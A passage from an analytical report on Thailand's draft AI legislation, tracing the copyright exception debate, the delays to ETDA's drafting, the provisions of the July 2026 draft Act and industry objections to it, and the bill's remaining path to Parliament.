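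The signatories could also cite newer decisions abroad. Australia rejected an exception in October 2025. In March 2026, the British government dropped its preference for a broad exception with an opt-out, after a consultation in which only 3% of 11,500 respondents supported new exceptions. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, and many had a direct stake, but the government's decision weakened any claim that Thailand would be falling behind without an exception.

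The letter values the global market for AI training datasets at nearly US$2.62 billion in 2024 and treats that figure as the size of the market for licences. This probably overstates the licence market, because companies also sell training data that no author or record label owns. More usefully, the letter explains that developers buy licences partly to get better material and partly to avoid being sued. Both sides therefore agree that training on unlicensed works carries legal risk. BSA's request would reduce that risk, which is part of what lets copyright owners charge for licences.

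Direct licensing in Thailand also has problems. IIPA, an American alliance of copyright industries, complains in its *2026 Special 301 Report on Copyright Protection and Enforcement* (2026) that "rogue" bodies pose as collecting societies, the organisations that license works for many owners at once. A developer who wanted to pay a thousand Thai songwriters might struggle to find out whom to pay. IIPA nonetheless describes Thai licensing as thriving and opposes a government plan that could bring owners into collective licensing without their consent.

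It was also unclear which law would contain an exception. The government was already preparing amendments to the Copyright Act so that Thailand could join a treaty on performers and sound recordings. IIPA urged the government not to add unrelated concepts to the amendments. The joint letter went to the Minister of Culture, with copies to the ministers of commerce and digital affairs, the intellectual property department and ETDA. An exception written by ETDA would have needed support well beyond the Ministry.

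### From the July target to a draft Act

ETDA planned to take the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025, just over five weeks after the later closing date. Tilleke & Gibbins had written in May that ETDA would first revise the text and hold another public hearing. Five weeks was very little time to review the comments, write a statute and consult on it again, so ETDA may have meant to bring the cabinet an outline.

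The draft law missed its cabinet date. Kosada Law's *Reading Thailand's Draft AI Law* (2026), published on 24 March, reported that ETDA was still working on the statutory language. The article describes the principles as "finalized" in June 2025, but it was the hearing that ended that month.

The government changed after the hearing. During the hearing, Paetongtarn Shinawatra was prime minister and Prasert Chandraruangthong was digital minister, according to ETDA's *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional AI Ethics Leader*. By May 2026 the digital minister was Chaichanok Chidchob. In January 2026, IIPA had expected a general election that quarter and noted that a pending film bill would need the new cabinet's approval.

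The AI law may have had to wait for the same reason, but IIPA does not discuss that law. An election in early 2026 also cannot explain why ETDA missed a date in July 2025. The statutory text was unfinished in March, so the cabinet had no complete bill to approve, regardless of who was in office.

On 1 and 2 April 2026, the Personal Data Protection Committee held a hearing on practical guidelines under the data protection law, after studying rules in Singapore, Britain, the EU and Japan. Tilleke & Gibbins described the guidelines as general and did not mention AI, though the law also applies to AI developers who use personal data.

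ETDA went further for state agencies, proposing to turn its voluntary AI governance guidelines into a mandatory framework for them. Its executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, described the proposal at an event in Bangkok on 29 June 2026. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports that ETDA hoped to start enforcing the framework within months. The framework would bind public hospitals but not private ones, for example, so it could replace only part of an AI law.

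Chaichana also announced that the AIGC, which the principles had put in charge of carrying out the law, would become the AI Governance Practice Center. It would focus on governance tools, training and international cooperation. This work did not require enforcement powers, which the AIGC would still need a statute to obtain.

At the same event, the government said it planned to finalise a draft AI Act. ETDA released a draft three days later, on 2 July, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). ETDA opened the hearing on 9 July, almost a year after the principles were due to reach the cabinet.

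## The draft Act of July 2026 and its path to Parliament

Sources differ on whether ETDA released the draft Act on 2 July 2026 or on 9 July, the day the formal hearing opened. Baker McKenzie (2026) gives the later date. The text was already circulating by 7 July, when Tun-atiruj (2026) reported in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* on a copy that MLex had obtained. The hearing closed on 14 August.

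On the closing day, BSA submitted a response that goes through the draft by section number and quotes parts of it. The law firms' summaries cover more provisions but give no section numbers. Together they show how far ETDA moved from the principles:

| Subject | Principles (2025) | Draft Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI | Sectoral regulators write the lists | The Act names two uses and a committee can add more (section 33) |
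| High-risk AI | Sectoral regulators write the lists | The cabinet designates systems by royal decree (section 35) |
| Liability for harm | Provider or deployer fell short of its duty of care | Joint and strict liability for damage from violations (section 62) |
| Foreign providers | Local representative, at least for high-risk AI | Local coordinator, at least for high-risk AI (section 40) |
| AI-generated content | General duty to label it or inform consumers | Separate duties for developers, deployers and platforms (sections 43 to 46) |
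| Sensitive contracts and data | No special rules reported | Mandatory contract terms and processing in Thailand (sections 48 to 50) |
| Stopping a service | Order from the enforcement agency and the sectoral regulator | Court order |

### Scope, prohibitions and high-risk AI

Under section 3, the Act would apply to anything that affects people in Thailand, wherever the processing takes place. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it would exempt personal and household use, research and development before release, and university research that an ethics committee has approved. A royal decree could add other exemptions.

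Section 5 defines an AI system as a computer system "developed using artificial intelligence techniques" that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. BSA objected that the draft does not define those techniques and suggested using the OECD's wording, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD wording would exclude a payroll program that follows fixed rules. It would probably still include a shop's sales-forecasting program that learns from past sales, so it would not fully resolve the complaint that the law covers too much ordinary software.

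The draft would prohibit using AI to manipulate people's thinking or behaviour by subliminal techniques, or to cause unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. Both bans would apply in every industry, without a regulator having to list the prohibited uses first. The 2022 draft decree would have banned social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public places, but the published summaries of the new draft do not mention these bans.

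Those bans could return through section 33, which lets a national AI committee announce further prohibited risks. Tilleke & Gibbins described this committee as forthcoming, while Digital Policy Alert reports that the Act would designate an existing one. BSA objected that the draft gives the committee no criteria to follow, and wanted ETDA to delete the prohibited class or at least replace it with a closed, periodically reviewed list of specific practices.

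The committee could ban a kind of AI by announcement, which would let it stop a dangerous product from spreading while Parliament was still debating an amendment. Oddly, a ban is the more serious step but would need less approval than adding extra duties to a lawful system, which would take a royal decree and therefore the cabinet's agreement. ETDA could add a check without losing speed by making the committee's bans temporary until the cabinet confirmed them.

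Under Section 35, a royal decree could designate AI as high-risk if it affects national security, health, the environment, energy, communications, transport and logistics, or public utilities, and a supervisory agency considers the designation necessary. Sectoral regulators would still start the process, but the cabinet would decide. This partly addresses BSA's warning that regulators would treat the same capability inconsistently, since the cabinet could compare their requests. It would not give companies a common test to apply in advance.

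The list of areas omits finance, employment and housing, so the credit-scoring system in the earlier example might not qualify as high-risk under section 35, even if the Bank of Thailand wanted it to. BSA's alternative would cover AI that makes consequential decisions about hiring, promotion, dismissal, credit, healthcare or housing. On this point, the software industry's proposal would protect borrowers and job applicants better than the government's draft. BSA also wanted designations to apply to specific uses rather than whole categories of systems, so that a hospital's appointment reminders would not carry the same duties as its diagnostic software.

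The draft Act would also create a class of AI that the principles did not have, for which a royal decree could require companies to notify a regulator, register or obtain a licence before deployment. Baker McKenzie treats AI subject to licensing as a separate category and lists a fourth for systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfake tools. Rajah & Tann Asia describes preventive measures and machine-readable labels for "medium-risk" systems. These additions partly answer a 2025 objection that the principles had no category between high-risk and general use.

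Providers of high-risk AI would have to make systems that are fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator could issue guidelines in 13 areas, including bias prevention, cybersecurity and complaint handling. Deployers would have to run a risk-management system, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee the AI, limit damage from incidents and report unforeseen risks. They would also have to keep logs for at least six months, whereas the principles had not specified how long.

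Rajah & Tann Asia points out that the draft gives little guidance on which precautions would be adequate or how to assess compliance. Netipatalachoochote and Pailler had made much the same criticism of the "appropriate measures" in the 2022 decree.

### Strict liability and the local coordinator

Vague duties matter more in the draft Act than in the principles, because breaching them could lead to strict liability. Under section 62, those liable for damage from a violation would have to pay even if they acted without intent or negligence.

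Suppose a Thai hospital uses foreign software to decide which emergency patients to see first, and a royal decree has designated such software high-risk. The developer knows that the software underestimates fever in infants but does not tell the hospital, which breaches the developer's duty of transparency. A baby waits four hours too long and suffers lasting harm. The parents would have to prove the violation and the resulting damage, but not that anyone was careless. Because liability is joint, they could probably claim the full amount from the hospital and leave it to recover the money from the developer.

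This would spare the parents a lawsuit abroad against a company that holds most of the evidence. The hospital also chose the software and has a contract with its maker. But the hospital may have followed every instruction and had no way to discover the fault. BSA wrote that section 62 does not require a party's own act or omission to have caused the damage, and that the effect of a deployer's compliance with its own duties is unclear.

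Tilleke & Gibbins' summary lists three defences: force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control), the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. BSA's summary mentions two without naming them. The draft may combine two of the three in one clause, or ETDA may have changed the text between 2 July and the hearing. The hospital would have no defence under either summary, since taking reasonable care is not a listed defence.

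BSA also objected that liability has no cap and applies equally to high-risk and low-risk systems. The second objection is overstated, because Section 62 covers damage from violations of the Act, which imposes almost no duties on a system like a recipe chatbot. The lack of a cap is a more serious concern for a small provider whose software many hospitals use, although courts do not usually cap ordinary negligence claims either.

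BSA wanted ETDA to remove section 62 and rely on existing civil law, which bases compensation on fault. Failing that, it proposed making each party liable only for what it controls, and protecting companies that follow the NIST or ISO risk-management frameworks. It would accept treating compliance with those frameworks as evidence of due care. That would bring the law close to the 2025 principles, but it would work only if ETDA also dropped strict liability, under which a defendant is liable even if it took due care.

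Sources also disagree about which foreign companies would have to appoint a representative in Thailand. Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that foreign providers serving Thai users or deployers must appoint a local coordinator or authorised representative, whose required authority may depend on the type of system. BSA describes the duty in section 40 as applying only to providers of high-risk AI. BSA's account is probably more reliable on that section, because it cites section 40 directly and lists it among the obligations that follow a high-risk designation. Another section could contain a lighter duty for other foreign providers.

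The second paragraph of section 40 includes the phrase "without any limitation of liability". BSA asked ETDA to remove the phrase and to let providers appoint a contact person in any country. A Thai court would find it easier to enforce a judgment against a representative in Bangkok than one in Singapore, which is presumably why ETDA wants a local representative, although a contact in Singapore could answer a regulator's emails just as well.

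### Marks on AI-generated content

The draft divides the work of identifying AI-generated content among three groups:

- Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video must assess the risks, reduce them and embed machine-readable marks in the output (section 43).
- People who put AI-generated content before the public must disclose its origin if it concerns certain subjects. These include elections, national security, the credibility of investments, the properties of food or drugs, impersonation and illegal acts (section 45).
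- Platforms must assess risks, offer a way to report content, verify AI content, display labels and prepare annual summaries (section 46).

An advertising agency that made a synthetic photograph of a beach would therefore not have to disclose its origin, though the file would carry a mark. If the photograph promoted a slimming pill and showed its supposed effects, the agency would have to tell viewers that it was synthetic. This narrowing is sensible because people would soon ignore labels if every retouched picture carried one, and the listed subjects are ones where deception can lose people money, harm their health or mislead them when they vote.

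BSA asked Thailand to accept C2PA, an open standard for content provenance, as the basis for the marks, and asked ETDA to exempt business outputs such as automated security logs. Both requests would save companies work without weakening protection against deepfakes. But a fraudster can remove a C2PA record by taking a screenshot of the image, so platforms would also need other ways to detect synthetic content.

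It also objected that the draft imposes duties on "developers" and "platform providers" without defining either term. A company that adds an image generator to its shopping app, for example, might not know whether it counts as a developer.

### Contracts and processing inside Thailand

Sections 48 to 50, which have no counterpart in the published accounts of the principles, cover AI services for state agencies and critical information infrastructure. Under Thailand's Cybersecurity Act, that infrastructure spans eight sectors, including banking and public health. The committee could designate suppliers as "contract-controlled" and set contract terms on matters such as security, risk management, data transfers abroad and what happens after a contract ends.

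A small public hospital has little power to negotiate with a large cloud company, so a mandatory term could help by guaranteeing that the hospital gets its records back when it changes supplier. Under section 49, a contract would include the prescribed terms even if the parties had left them out, but BSA complained that companies might not know those terms when they negotiate. It preferred non-binding guidelines and pointed out that the EU offers public buyers model clauses that they can adapt.

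Section 50 would let the committee protect "data of national importance", which the draft does not define, by requiring certain services to process data in Thailand. BSA, whose members include cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, has a commercial interest in opposing this, but its security argument deserves attention. Software that detects cyberattacks compares activity across customers in many countries. If a Thai bank's system could process data only in Thailand, it might miss an attack that had already hit a bank elsewhere.

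Local processing could make it easier for Thai authorities to inspect a system and secure data during a dispute. Rajah & Tann Asia ranks Thailand's data centre market fourth in ASEAN, so suppliers could use existing facilities. As a fallback, BSA proposed limiting the requirement to a published list of government uses with a direct link to national security. This would preserve most of the benefit while letting other buyers choose foreign services.

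### Courts, fines and the sandbox

The draft gives companies more protection against a shutdown than the principles did. The regulator could order a provider or deployer to correct inadequate measures, but it would need the minister's approval and then a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. If a provider still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to make internet service providers block the system in Thailand. Court review will take longer than a direct order from the regulator, which could matter if a system is causing harm every day.

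Administrative fines range from 1 million to 5 million baht. For a company with many users, compensation under section 62 could cost far more.

Rajah & Tann Asia found that the draft does not clearly designate a single regulator, although BSA refers to an "Office" that would order corrections and impose fines. ETDA has not presented its AI Governance Practice Center as an enforcement body. SpringNews (2026) reports plans for the centre to use impact assessments and risk testing in 2027.

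The draft keeps the sandbox and adds data-sharing infrastructure run through the Big Data Institute, a public organisation. Companies that follow approved self-regulatory practices could have an advantage when they apply for government investment promotion. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, measures related to launching AI products would take effect as soon as the government published the Act. The chapters on risk control, supervision and serious incidents would take effect 180 days later.

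BSA feared that the 180 days would run out before companies knew which systems were high-risk, so it asked for 12 to 18 months after the relevant rules appear. A company could hardly breach the high-risk duties while no decree applied to its system. The danger is that a later decree could take effect immediately, but the cabinet could avoid this by giving each decree its own starting date. The marking duties are a more immediate problem because they would bind developers after 180 days even if the committee had not yet announced a standard.

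### The copyright exception and the rights of individuals

The draft Act probably drops the text and data mining exception. The published summaries do not mention one, and BSA, which had asked for an exception in 2025, neither welcomed nor requested one in its response to the draft Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) refers to provisions on data reuse together with the sandbox, but permission to reuse personal data in a trial would not allow a developer to copy novels or news articles for training.

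The same sources do not mention a right to an explanation of an AI decision or a right to contest one. Complaint handling is one of the 13 areas for possible guidelines, but a guideline is much weaker than a legally enforceable right. If ETDA did drop these rights, the draft made it easier to get compensation for harm but left people with few ways to correct a decision before it harmed them.

### Whether Thailand should legislate now

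The published responses again come mostly from businesses and their lawyers, and few defend particular provisions. BSA supported the risk-based approach and content marking in general. Rajah & Tann Asia called the draft an important milestone and noted that Vietnam had already enacted a similar risk-based law, the first in Southeast Asia. Similar laws in neighbouring countries would make compliance easier for companies that operate across the region, if the details also matched.

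In September 2026, PostToday reported that Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, thought Thailand should set up a risk-based framework but did not need to rush into strict rules on the European model. He preferred Singapore's approach, which relies on practical guidelines that organisations can adapt. He also wanted a study of the likely effects before anyone drafted a law, and regular reviews with companies, academics and civil society.

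He proposed using existing laws first against problems such as cloned voices in scams and discrimination in hiring. This works better for scams than for hiring, since fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, and UNESCO found no explicit right in Thai data protection law to refuse an automated decision. The draft Act would not help the applicant much unless the discrimination was broad enough to fall under section 33.

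According to MLex, the data protection regulator has also urged organisations to strengthen their AI governance now under existing law instead of waiting for an AI law. Its chair, Thienchai Na Nakorn, said it was preparing guidance on AI. This advice is compatible with passing a new law later, because data protection law does not cover a system that miscalculates the load on a power grid.

### The remaining steps

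After the hearing, the draft still had to go through these stages:

1. ETDA reviews the comments, consults other agencies and revises the text.
2. The Ministry submits the bill to the cabinet for approval in principle.
3. The Council of State, the government's legal adviser, examines the wording.
4. The bill goes through a House coordination committee to the House of Representatives, and then to the Senate.
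5. The monarch signs the Act and the government publishes it in the Government Gazette.

As of early December 2026, the bill was most likely still at the first stage or waiting for the cabinet. Bangkokbiznews reported on the 39 bills that had cabinet approval by 20 October. It named all five at the Council of State and both at the coordination committee, and the AI bill was not among them. It named only some of the 32 bills in the House and Senate, but the AI bill is very unlikely to have passed the cabinet and the Council of State and reached Parliament in the nine weeks since its hearing closed. On 18 November, Post Today described ETDA as still pushing the draft and did not report cabinet approval.

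During the hearing, Rajah & Tann Asia estimated six to twenty-four months, which would mean a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. The early end now looks unrealistic, because even if Parliament passed the bill quickly, the main duties would not apply until 180 days after publication.
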